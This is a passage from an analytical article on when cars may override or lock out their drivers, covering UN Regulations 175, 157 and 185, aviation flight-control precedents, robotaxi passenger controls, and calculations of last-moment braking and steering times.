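Two years later the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation 175. It entered into force on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations lists 59 parties that apply it, among them Japan, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Countries that apply the regulation don't have to make the function compulsory, but Japan has chosen to. Its transport ministry (MLIT) set out the plan in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175関係）* (2025). New models must have ACPE from September 2028, or a year later if they are imported.

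In the test, the car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going with nothing in the way.

A car that starts 1.5 metres from a wall and accelerates steadily at 3 metres per second squared reaches the wall after one second, at 10.8 km/h. With ACPE it may hit the wall at no more than 7.6 km/h, which is 30% slower. At 5 metres per second squared, the car would reach the wall at 13.9 km/h without ACPE, and the 8 km/h ceiling is then the stricter limit. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, a 30% cut in speed removes about half the energy. The rule therefore allows an impact that dents the bumper but is meant to prevent one that sends the car through a shop window.

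The UN forum has since extended the requirements. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026) compares the two versions:

| | Original version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Vehicles, walls and pedestrians |
| Starting condition | Standstill | Standstill or creeping |
| Vehicles that must have it in Japan | Cars with fewer than ten seats | The same cars, and goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |

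The table covers only vehicles without a driver-operated clutch. "Creeping" means the slow roll of an automatic when the driver has released the brake. A creeping car passes if it avoids the obstacle or has stopped accelerating by the time it makes contact, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175 関係）* (2025). Under that wording, a car could roll into a pedestrian at creeping speed and still pass. Japan will apply the amended version to new models from September 2030 and to existing models from September 2032.

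While the function acts, the driver can still steer and brake, and can end the conflict by lifting his foot off the pedal. The car must show a visual warning. If the driver has switched the function off in advance, the car must show that it is off, and rules govern when it comes back on.

MLIT's summary of the requirements doesn't specify how long the car must hold back power, and it doesn't mention any way for the driver to override the car while it does so. The test lasts about a second, so a car could pass whether it restores power after the driver keeps pressing the accelerator for several seconds or never restores it. The difference matters to a driver whose car has mistaken something harmless for a wall, for instance at a junction or on a railway crossing.

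### What the rule leaves out

At the first meeting of a UN group on a global version of the regulation, in November 2025, Canada's representative presented 14 collisions in which a driver had pressed the wrong pedal. GlobalAutoRegs reports that only a few of them would have triggered ACPE under Regulation 175. These cases show that the regulation's test covers only some of the situations in which drivers press the wrong pedal. They are too few to estimate how many crashes the function would prevent, and Canada may not have chosen them to be representative.

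Japanese officials have found a similar gap. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*, a plan for testing ACPE in moving cars, notes that pedal-error accidents in moving cars happen at speeds from low to high and appear to cause large losses to society. Japan's consumer safety ratings have covered ACPE since 2018 and could extend that coverage to moving cars in 2027 at the earliest.

The rule would not have covered the Paris crash either, because the car was moving faster than creeping speed and had no obstacle close ahead.

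The UN group planned research for 2026 on widening the conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists papers from March 2026 on tests by Transport Canada, on Korean cases and on a driving-simulator experiment proposed by carmakers and their suppliers. But the narrow conditions make the lock-out defensible. Hardly anyone has a reason to floor the accelerator a metre from a wall, whereas drivers at 50 km/h do it to overtake or to join faster traffic. Each extension would stop more pedal errors but also block more drivers who meant to accelerate.

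### The clause in UN Regulation 157

Regulators had already accepted a lock-out in a more automated setting. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. A person must still sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

Normally the driver can override the system. Steering input takes precedence once it exceeds a threshold of force and duration. This threshold must vary with whether the driver is attentive, which the car may judge from where the driver is looking. The driver's braking takes precedence if it is harder than the system's, and accelerator input may take precedence too.

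Paragraph 6.3.6 makes an exception to all three rules. The effect of the driver's input on any control "may be reduced or suppressed" if the system has detected an imminent collision risk due to that input. For example, a driver might wake with a start and pull the wheel towards a car alongside. Another paragraph allows the system to delay handing over control during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk has passed.

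The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that leads to a collision unless the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more. At that rate, the stopping distance in metres is the square of the speed in metres per second, divided by ten. A car travelling at 60 km/h therefore needs 28 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds without braking. At 130 km/h it needs 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds. The faster the car is going, the earlier the risk counts as imminent.

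The clause permits the car to refuse a command but does not require it to, so a manufacturer may build a system that always yields to the driver. It applies only when the driver's input is the source of the risk, which excludes a driver who reacts clumsily to a danger that already exists. It covers any control, including the brake, so the car could in principle soften an emergency stop that would cause a lorry to hit it from behind.

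The clause is hard to reconcile with the principle in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system at any time. The numbered paragraphs contain the approval requirements, and a manufacturer would presumably rely on them. Drivers who have heard only the general principle may be surprised if the car refuses a command.

The clause should not be read as a precedent for all cars. A system that drives for long periods monitors the driver and the traffic on every side, and it must meet much stricter requirements than AEB. A cheap car with one forward camera cannot detect whether the lane the driver is steering into is empty.

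### What aircraft show

Aircraft designers have argued about lock-outs since the 1980s, when computers began to process the pilot's commands before they reached the wings. Airbus chose hard limits. On the A320, while the flight computers are working normally, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, stall the aircraft or load the wings beyond 2.5 g, however far he moves the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The controls grow heavier as the aircraft approaches the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

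Supporters of hard limits argue that they let a frightened pilot pull back at once without working out how much the aircraft can take. Boeing's supporters reply that pilots may someday need more than the limit allows. They point to a China Airlines 747 that fell some 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, damaged the tail and landed safely. Hard limits might have prevented the dive, so the incident supports neither side as clearly as people claim. Both manufacturers' aircraft have flown safely for decades, and the accident record has not settled the argument.

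Advocates of machine authority often cite the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014. Pilots in tight turns can lose consciousness or track of which way is up. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, and if the pilot has not reacted by the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid the collision. The Air Force has credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots.

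This is good evidence that a machine can safely act without being asked when it waits until the last moment. But it does little to support locking the driver out, because the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick. The system also rarely has to refuse a command, since an unconscious pilot gives none.

The main objection from aviation is based on MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall. It did so on false readings in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in two crashes. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it, although the pilots could counter it with the trim switches and cut off the motor that moved the tail.

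Defenders of lock-outs answer that MCAS broke basic design rules because it relied on a single sensor and acted repeatedly, more than twenty times on the first flight. They add that the crews fought it for minutes, whereas a lock-out in a car would last about a second. All this is true, but Boeing's redesign did more than make the system compare two sensors and act only once per event. It also gave the pilots back a physical override by limiting the system's force so that they could always overcome it with the column.

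A second or third sensor does not remove the danger either. A Qantas Airbus A330 had the redundancy that MCAS lacked, with three units measuring airspeed and angle, but in October 2008 one of them sent out false spikes in its data. A flaw in the flight computers' software let the spikes through, and the aircraft's hard protection acted on a stall that was not happening. The aircraft twice pitched down in level flight, injuring more than a hundred people. The captain reported that pulling back on his stick had no effect at first.

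A car has an advantage over an aircraft in such a case because it can usually stop safely. If ACPE wrongly withholds power in a car park, the car stands still. But wrongly blocking the steering on a motorway is closer to what happened on the A330.

### When the car may refuse

Supporters of this view state their conditions in different places, and some conditions are stricter than others:

- The person has no time to respond. This is the exception that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allow for high-risk decisions.
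- The driver has failed to do what the situation requires, or is doing what it rules out. Inagaki and Sheridan would let the machine act in both cases, preferably with a way for the driver to take authority back.
- The driver's input is itself the cause of an imminent collision. Regulation 157 requires this before a system may suppress the input.
- The function must do no harm and must not get in the way of normal operation. The F-16's designers put both ahead of preventing the crash.

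Supporters who have learned from MCAS would add that a single faulty sensor must never be able to trigger a refusal, and that the car must obey the driver again once the danger has passed.

ACPE in front of a wall meets the third condition almost by definition, and comes close to the fourth because a false activation from standstill usually does little harm. The Paris crash, which prompted the French recommendation, does not meet the third, because the car had probably braked by mistake. A lock-out would have prevented the crash only by prolonging the mistaken braking.

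## The view that a car driving itself needs no override from its occupants

A lock-out in an ordinary car takes control away from a driver, but a car with an ADS may have no driver. The person inside may be asleep, drunk or a child, or the car may be empty on its way to collect someone. People who hold this view treat the occupants as passengers. A taxi passenger chooses the destination and can ask the driver to stop but has no brake pedal, and few people think that adding one would make taxis safer.

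Supporters add that putting a control within the occupants' reach creates a hazard. A driver who overrides automatic emergency braking (AEB) has usually been watching the traffic, but a passenger in a self-driving car may look up from a phone, see a lorry alongside and grab the wheel while the car is already responding to it.

Two incidents in 2018 involving test vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, show how driver override can go wrong, even with trained staff at the wheel. In June a test driver fell asleep on a Californian motorway and touched the accelerator, which turned the system off, and the van hit the central barrier. In October another test driver took over to avoid a car moving into his lane, steered right and hit a motorcyclist. Waymo later said that its software would have avoided the collision, though the company had an interest in that conclusion. Two cases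 are too few to show how often human intervention makes things worse.

### What passengers may notice

Critics reply that passengers notice things sensors miss, such as smoke from the battery or a coat caught in the door. Passengers may also realise that the system has gone wrong. Around the end of 2024, a Waymo car in Arizona kept circling a car park while its passenger, who had a flight to catch, asked a support agent on the phone to stop it. A passenger may also fall ill, or be afraid of someone else in the car.

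Occupants sometimes need a way to make the car stop and let them out, but this doesn't require a steering wheel. A stop request differs from an override because the automated system still controls where and how the car stops. Passenger alarms on some metro lines work the same way. If one is set off between stations, the train continues to the next platform, where staff can help.

A stop request does not help passengers when stopping puts them in danger. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and harassed the woman inside, and the car stayed where it was. A driver might have reversed away. Supporters of this view have no complete answer to such cases. They can reply only that the cases are rare, and that giving every passenger pedals to deal with them would expose every trip to mistaken or drunken use of the pedals.

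### Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34bis, in force since 14 July 2022, deems that requirement satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and the country's own legislation on how such vehicles may operate. The article has effect only within the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a car that may lawfully drive itself in one country may need a driver in the next.

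Unlike paragraph 5bis of Article 8, Article 34bis contains no condition about an override or an off-switch. The treaty therefore does not require that a car's occupants be able to override an ADS or switch it off, but a national parliament can still require this.

### Taking back control under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, the UN's first set of technical rules for an automated driving system, lets the driver look away from the road but not sleep. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, in the past 30 seconds. It warns an unavailable driver and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over. It also issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

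The driver can take back control with a dedicated switch. The switch must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure that the driver is steering when the driver uses it. Overriding the system with the wheel or a pedal also switches it off, but only if the driver is holding the wheel.

Because of the condition about holding the wheel, a driver who presses a pedal hard enough with no hands on the wheel triggers a transition demand, but the car goes on steering. The Waymo van of June 2018 lacked this protection, so a sleeping driver's foot on the pedal switched off the steering as well. In an emergency, the regulation gives the car more latitude and, for example, lets it suppress an input that would cause a collision.

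Once the driver has taken over, the car must not automatically switch to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, because the driver might think the car is still driving itself. It may reduce its steering support gradually, and automatic emergency braking must stay on.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre, step by step

A transition demand may also come because the system cannot continue. The reason may be a planned event, such as the motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a lorry. If nobody responds, Regulation 157 leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre in these steps:

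1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. Any film on the car's own screen stops.
2. Within four seconds the demand becomes more insistent and, if the car is moving, includes a warning that the driver can feel. The car keeps driving and may slow down.
3. After at least ten seconds without a response, the manoeuvre begins. The hazard lights come on, and the car aims to slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
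4. The car heads for the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances. If it can change lanes, this may be the hard shoulder, but it normally waits three seconds before starting to move across. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.
5. Once the car is stationary, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car does not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

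The driver can still interrupt the manoeuvre by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that he is attentive, for example by detecting that he is looking at the road ahead or at the mirrors. A driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel while looking at his lap would fail this test, although he could still override the system by steering hard enough.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds of waiting, then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The whole sequence takes about 19 seconds and 524 metres. For a planned event such as an exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, so a car that holds its speed must issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, the total distance is about 200 metres.

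### Whether other traffic can cope

Attentive drivers behind should be able to cope with the braking. A driver who follows at 130 km/h with a one-second gap and takes 1.5 seconds to react must brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared to stop in time, roughly half of what a modern car can manage on a dry road. A lorry or a distracted driver has less margin.

A car standing in a motorway lane is more dangerous, because drivers who come upon it later have seen none of this. The regulation reduces this risk by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The hard shoulder may still be blocked, though, and some motorways don't have one.

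Experience with robotaxis comes mostly from city streets. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that these requests had surged. Traffic can usually get round one stopped car, but a hundred cars stopping for the same reason can obstruct a city, including its fire engines. Assessing one car at a time will not reveal this risk.

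Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about six metres.

The draft of the new global rules required an ADS to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American industry's trade body, supports the aim of limiting harm after a crash but objects that the wording assumes such agents are nearby. On a remote road at night, a damaged car could block a fast lane for a long time. Even so, the Cruise crash makes it hard to argue that the car should move before somebody has looked underneath it.

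### When the system itself fails

A minimal risk manoeuvre needs a working computer, sensors and brakes. Regulation 157 has separate provisions for severe failures, which include the loss of an electronic control unit, the power supply or the brakes. The failure of a single sensor doesn't normally count as severe. In a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately instead of waiting ten seconds, and may brake harder than usual. The manufacturer may also change how the driver overrides the system or switches it off, provided it declares the method and the testing body assesses whether control can pass safely to the driver. The drafters accepted that a car in this state may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements.

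If nobody inside can take over, the car needs a second way to stop that does not depend on the first. Typically, a backup computer monitors a regular signal from the main one. If the signal stops, the backup brakes the car along a path the main computer had already calculated. Heavy lorries have long had a mechanical equivalent, in which springs apply the brakes if the air pressure fails. Waymo says its cars carry a backup computer of this kind, with separate backups for steering, braking and power.

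The stored path keeps the car on the road in a bend, but it goes out of date as other people move. A stop at 4 metres per second squared takes about 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, long enough for a cyclist to enter the path, and about nine seconds from 130 km/h. If the backup has no working sensors, the car cannot detect these movements while it stops.

The best reason to keep a steering wheel in any car that has a driver's seat is that the electronics could fail completely. An adult who is awake in that seat could then steer round a cyclist, as long as the steering wheel still turns the road wheels without the electronics. The steering wheel would not help a passenger who is asleep or in the back.

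### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The UN's vehicle regulation forum approved two sets of rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The two sets share a technical basis but differ in legal force because they belong to different treaties.

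UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. It was not in force when the forum voted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation takes effect at about the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave an estimate of about one month, but the official notice is authoritative.

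The June vote established Global Technical Regulation 26, a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), after a vote establishes such a regulation, each country starts its own process to incorporate all or part of it, or gives notice that it cannot. A manufacturer therefore has to follow the regulation only where national law adopts it.

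Both sets of rules cover systems that need a person, called a fallback user, to take over when the system reaches its limits, as well as systems that do not. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, reports that the drafts require safeguards against foreseeable misuse, "such as disabling manual controls when the ADS is active". The natural reading is that a manufacturer could disable the steering wheel and pedals while the car drives itself. This differs greatly from the general principle of override in Regulation 157.

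The blog gives disabled controls as an example of a safeguard, not as a requirement for every car. A system with a fallback user still needs a way to return control to them, and the drafters have worked on how to check that they are ready. One paragraph of Regulation 185 refers to whether the user's gaze is on the area relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which publishes summaries of the drafting papers, a proposed explanation divides that area into the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instruments. A glance at one of these might be enough, depending on the situation.

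A vehicle without a driver's seat has no driver controls to disable. The forum amended around ninety existing regulations at the same session, partly to accommodate such designs. The main concern for passengers is how the car stops when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. In April 2026, the standards body SAE proposed guidance clarifying that systems must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback user (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). But the drafting group had not fully explored how the two kinds of system would differ in reaching a safe state, and its experts recommended leaving out one explanation of the subject rather than speculating (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

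The argument that passengers need no override depends on the system driving well. The global rules require it to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody has defined that driver in measurable terms. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely less on strict tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). This is probably unavoidable for a machine that must handle countless situations, but it means that a passenger without a brake pedal depends on an official to assess the safety case well.

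The drafters have listed ADS deactivation among the provisions that need amendment or improvement. GlobalAutoRegs records a plan for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Automatic emergency braking in a car with an ADS

A car with an automated driving system (ADS) may also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), and the two could conflict. For example, the ADS might plan to pass close to a parked van while AEB predicts a collision and brakes. In an ordinary car, the driver could override the braking with the accelerator or steering wheel, but a sleeping passenger cannot.

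GRVA's proposal for the 2026 amendment to Regulation 152 adds three paragraphs (5.4.4.1 to 5.4.4.3) of special provisions for vehicles with an ADS. They are in the same part of the regulation as the rule on turning off AEB through stability control, which suggests that they concern when AEB may be inactive and do not change the driver's power to interrupt the braking. The wider review that produced the amendment also supports this reading. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists "overlap with ADS capabilities" among the issues that the experts had closed.

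Letting the automated driving system (ADS) take over the work of automatic emergency braking (AEB) would remove the conflict. But AEB that runs on its own sensors and computer could catch a mistake by the ADS, so a manufacturer that turns AEB off has to show that the ADS contains an equally independent check.

### What robotaxi passengers and remote staff can do

Waymo's passengers can use the app or a screen in the car to ask it to pull over. The car looks for a suitable place to stop, so this may take a while. Passengers can also change the destination, end the ride early, or call a support agent. Many of Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but Waymo forbids passengers to touch them or to sit in the driver's seat.

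The robotaxi made by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals, so its occupants cannot take over the driving. American vehicle standards are written for cars with such controls, and AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a digest for licensing authorities, lists a temporary exemption that Zoox received from parts of them.

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, give occupants a right to stop the vehicle by requiring a means for them to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The rules do not give passengers a way to steer or brake the car themselves. They cover, among other uses, vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, including "dual mode" vehicles, which a person can also drive.

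Much of the driver's former authority has passed to people outside the car. Waymo's remote staff can respond to the car's requests for information, tell it that a lane is closed or propose a path around an obstacle. Waymo says that the car evaluates this advice and remains in control, so it should reject a proposed path that leads into a wall. Remote staff therefore do not drive the car, and it can brake without waiting for the mobile network.

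Police officers also have authority over the car. Under guidance that Britain proposed for Regulation 185, an automated driving system would need a strategy for detecting and responding to police instructions to pull over, give way or avoid a road, whether given by siren, lights or written sign. The manufacturer could meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car.

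The first version of the global rules does not address remote assistance, so countries have to decide in national law what remote staff may command. Germany did so in 2021. Its road traffic act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres for a driverless vehicle remotely. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and if the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state instead. The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle at any time, and the vehicle must always carry out that command.

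## How much time is left for a driver to overrule the car

A driver with half a second left before a crash has little use for a right to overrule the car. Supporters of a lock-out conclude that the car may as well ignore the driver for that half second. Testing this requires knowing how late the car can act, which depends on speed and grip, and how long drivers take to notice, decide and move, which researchers have to measure.

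### The last moment to brake

A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*a* to stop. Dividing that distance by *v* gives the TTC at which it must start braking to stop just short of a stationary obstacle:

TTC = v ÷ 2a

The current UN rules for AEB, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces as a draft national standard, treat a dry road with good grip as allowing braking at 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, the last moment to brake comes 0.77 seconds before impact at 50 km/h and 2.0 seconds before impact at 130 km/h. If a wet road allows only 5 metres per second squared, the times are 1.4 and 3.6 seconds. Brake pressure also takes a few tenths of a second to build, so braking must start slightly earlier.

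AEB does not have to start this early, because the UN performance targets allow some impacts. They require the car to slow from 60 to 35 km/h, which takes about 10 metres at 9 metres per second squared. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 0.6 seconds, so a system that only just passes can wait until about 0.6 seconds before the collision. The result is almost the same for the targets at 45, 50 and 55 km/h. Better systems brake sooner, but they then more often interrupt a driver who was about to deal with the danger.

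### The last moment to steer

A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a_lat* moves a distance *y* = ½ × *a_lat* × *t*² in time *t*. The time it needs to move clear of an obstacle is therefore:

t = √(2y ÷ a_lat)

To pass an obstacle directly ahead, a car has to move over by about its own width, say 1.8 metres. In a hard swerve at 7 metres per second squared this takes √(3.6 ÷ 7), or about 0.72 seconds. Speed does not appear in the formula. (Below roughly 25 km/h a car cannot turn tightly enough to reach that acceleration, but it can then brake in much less time anyway.)

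| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Time in which only steering works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.72 s | None |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.72 s | 0.05 s |
| 90 km/h | 1.39 s | 0.72 s | 0.67 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.01 s | 0.72 s | 1.29 s |

The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer coincide at about 46 km/h. Above that speed, a driver can still steer clear for a while after braking has become too late, so a car that ignored the steering wheel would prevent the only manoeuvre that could still avoid a collision. This is a good reason to let steering interrupt automatic emergency braking (AEB).

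Another reason is that braking and steering share the tyres' grip. On a road that allows 9 metres per second squared in total, a car braking at 5, the minimum braking demand that UN rules set for AEB, has about 7.5 left for steering. A car braking at the full 9 has almost none, so a driver who wants to swerve needs the car to brake less hard.

The crossover speed depends on the driver and the obstacle. Many drivers have never swerved at 7 metres per second squared, and one who manages only 4 needs 0.95 seconds to clear the obstacle, which raises the crossover to about 61 km/h. If the obstacle blocks only half the car's width, a swerve at 7 metres per second squared takes 0.51 seconds and the crossover falls to 33 km/h. The formula covers only the time until the car draws level with the obstacle. It leaves out choosing which way to swerve and straightening up afterwards, possibly in a lane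 that someone else is using.

### The cut-in formula in UN Regulation 157

Automated lane keeping systems also have to deal with obstacles that move, such as a slower car that changes lanes just in front. The United Nations regulation on these systems requires them to avoid a collision with such a car if

TTC > v_rel ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

where *v_rel* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first part is the last moment to brake again, for a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The extra 0.35 seconds appears to allow for the system's reaction and the build-up of brake pressure. The regulation measures the TTC when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. It applies the requirement only if that car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

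The formula gives 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds at a closing speed of 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second), 1.28 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.74 seconds at 60 km/h. These times correspond to gaps of about 4.5, 14 and 29 metres.

For comparison, an annex to the regulation models a competent and careful human driver who brakes but never steers. This driver begins to evaluate the risk when the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Evaluating the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

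A fair comparison measures both times from the first noticeable sideways movement, which adds 0.72 seconds to the formula. The model driver's times below are the sum of the 1.15 seconds before braking, about 0.3 seconds for the braking to build up, and the shortest time before impact at which braking at 7.6 metres per second squared can still prevent a collision.

| Closing speed | Regulation's formula | Formula, from first visible movement | Model driver, from first noticeable movement |
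|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |

The regulation therefore requires the machine to do only slightly better than the model driver, and almost no better at high closing speeds. The model driver reacts later but brakes harder. Manufacturers can build faster systems, but approval under this formula does not show that a particular system reacts faster. Anyone who argues for locking out the driver because machines react faster needs separate evidence about that system.

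In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) simulated many cut-ins with these and other models. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the model driver crashed in 25.5% of cases and a car following the formula crashed in 14.9%. At 70 to 130 km/h, the figures were 26.9% and 20.8%. Many of the simulated cut-ins were extreme, so the percentages can be used to rank the models but not to predict crash rates on real roads.

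A third model did much better, crashing in 5.6% of the slower cases and 11.5% of the faster ones. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's research centre, attributes this to the model slowing gently when another car starts to look threatening, as a defensive driver would, whereas the formula and the model driver either do nothing or brake fully. So the time left in an emergency partly depends on what the driver did a few seconds earlier. A driver who has been watching the other car may also know something about it when AEB intervenes.

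### How fast drivers react

Drivers who are watching the road can come close to the model. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes a simulator experiment by Soudbakhsh, Eskandarian and Moreau, in which people drove at 90 km/h on a road with one lane each way. When an obstacle appeared, they took 0.7 seconds on average to recognise it and begin to steer, which triggered an automatic swerve lasting 1.13 seconds on average. In a 1977 experiment from the same review, the separate stages between the obstacle's appearance and the start of the manoeuvre add up to 0.8 to 1.0 seconds.

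The drivers in the first experiment triggered the swerve at an average time to collision (TTC) of 1.21 seconds. At 90 km/h on a dry road, the last moment to brake is 1.39 seconds before impact. The average driver therefore chose to steer when braking alone could no longer have prevented the collision, and the car carried out the manoeuvre. Some drivers triggered the swerve later than average, and a safety rule has to work for them too.

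Drivers react later when the car has been partly driving itself. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator used a system that steered and controlled speed until it reached its limits in a bend. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. All of them entered the oncoming lane.

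Trust in the system can add to the delay. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) measured how soon people braked after adaptive cruise control lost track of a trailer ahead. Those who crashed had mostly trusted the system more, and they braked later than those who did not. Drivers also don't seem to notice when they are slow. *Linking Behaviour and Perception* compared two ways of sharing the steering, one in which driver and car both apply force to the wheel and one in which they take turns.

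*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found that drivers reacted faster to simulated failures when they shared steering with the car. Contrary to what the researchers expected, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more strongly that they had enough control.

Taking over from a system that does all the driving involves more steps. Drivers look at the instruments, find the wheel and pedals and switch the automation off, in no fixed order, and they may watch the road less than usual for up to 15 seconds after the request. Louw et al. restricted what drivers could see during automated driving. The less drivers had seen, the longer they took to resume control, but this did not affect when they began to avoid a collision, which depended on how quickly the collision was approaching. Drivers may therefore have the wheel in their hands well before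 they decide to act.

### The warning before the braking

The UN rules require AEB to warn the driver 0.8 seconds before it brakes for a car ahead, but only when the closing speed is too high for the system to avoid the collision by itself. For a system that just meets the targets, that is above about 40 km/h. For pedestrians and cyclists, the warning may come as late as the start of braking.

If a car brakes automatically 0.6 seconds before impact and warns the driver 0.8 seconds before that, the warning comes 1.4 seconds before impact. At 60 km/h, the last moment to brake is 0.93 seconds before impact, so the driver has less than half a second after the warning to get the brakes fully on, but the model driver needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising the danger. A driver as quick as the average in the 90 km/h experiment would have just enough time to begin swerving. The warning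 helps a driver who is already partly aware of the danger, but it can do little for one who is looking at a phone.

In January 2026, Australia proposed aligning the rule for cars with those for pedestrians and cyclists, according to GRVA. It withdrew that version and submitted another, which GRVA passed to the new working group on AEB in May. Carmakers and their suppliers agreed with dropping the 0.8-second requirement but found the proposed text hard to understand, and suggested requiring a warning no later than the start of braking. At the group's meeting on 18 June, participants raised safety concerns and Australia withdrew its proposal to remove the requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The requirement therefore still stands, and the industry bodies, Britain and Australia are to draft a clarification.

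Without the 0.8-second warning, AEB could wait longer before deciding whether to brake, which Inagaki and Sheridan claim is an advantage of automatic braking. But the driver would lose the only chance to overrule it before the brakes come on. A false warning also does much less harm than false braking. In the simulator experiment in *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two-thirds of drivers released the accelerator after a warning with no visible cause, and only 6.2% braked.

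### Starting the right action and cancelling the wrong one

People who say that drivers are too slow may mean that a driver cannot start the right action in time. The evidence for this is good. The model driver needs 1.15 seconds to begin braking, and at 50 km/h the last moment to brake is 0.77 seconds before impact. If an obstacle appears too late for the driver to react, only the car can brake in time, and it has to do so without waiting for the driver's approval. This justifies automatic braking, but it does not require the car to ignore the driver afterwards.

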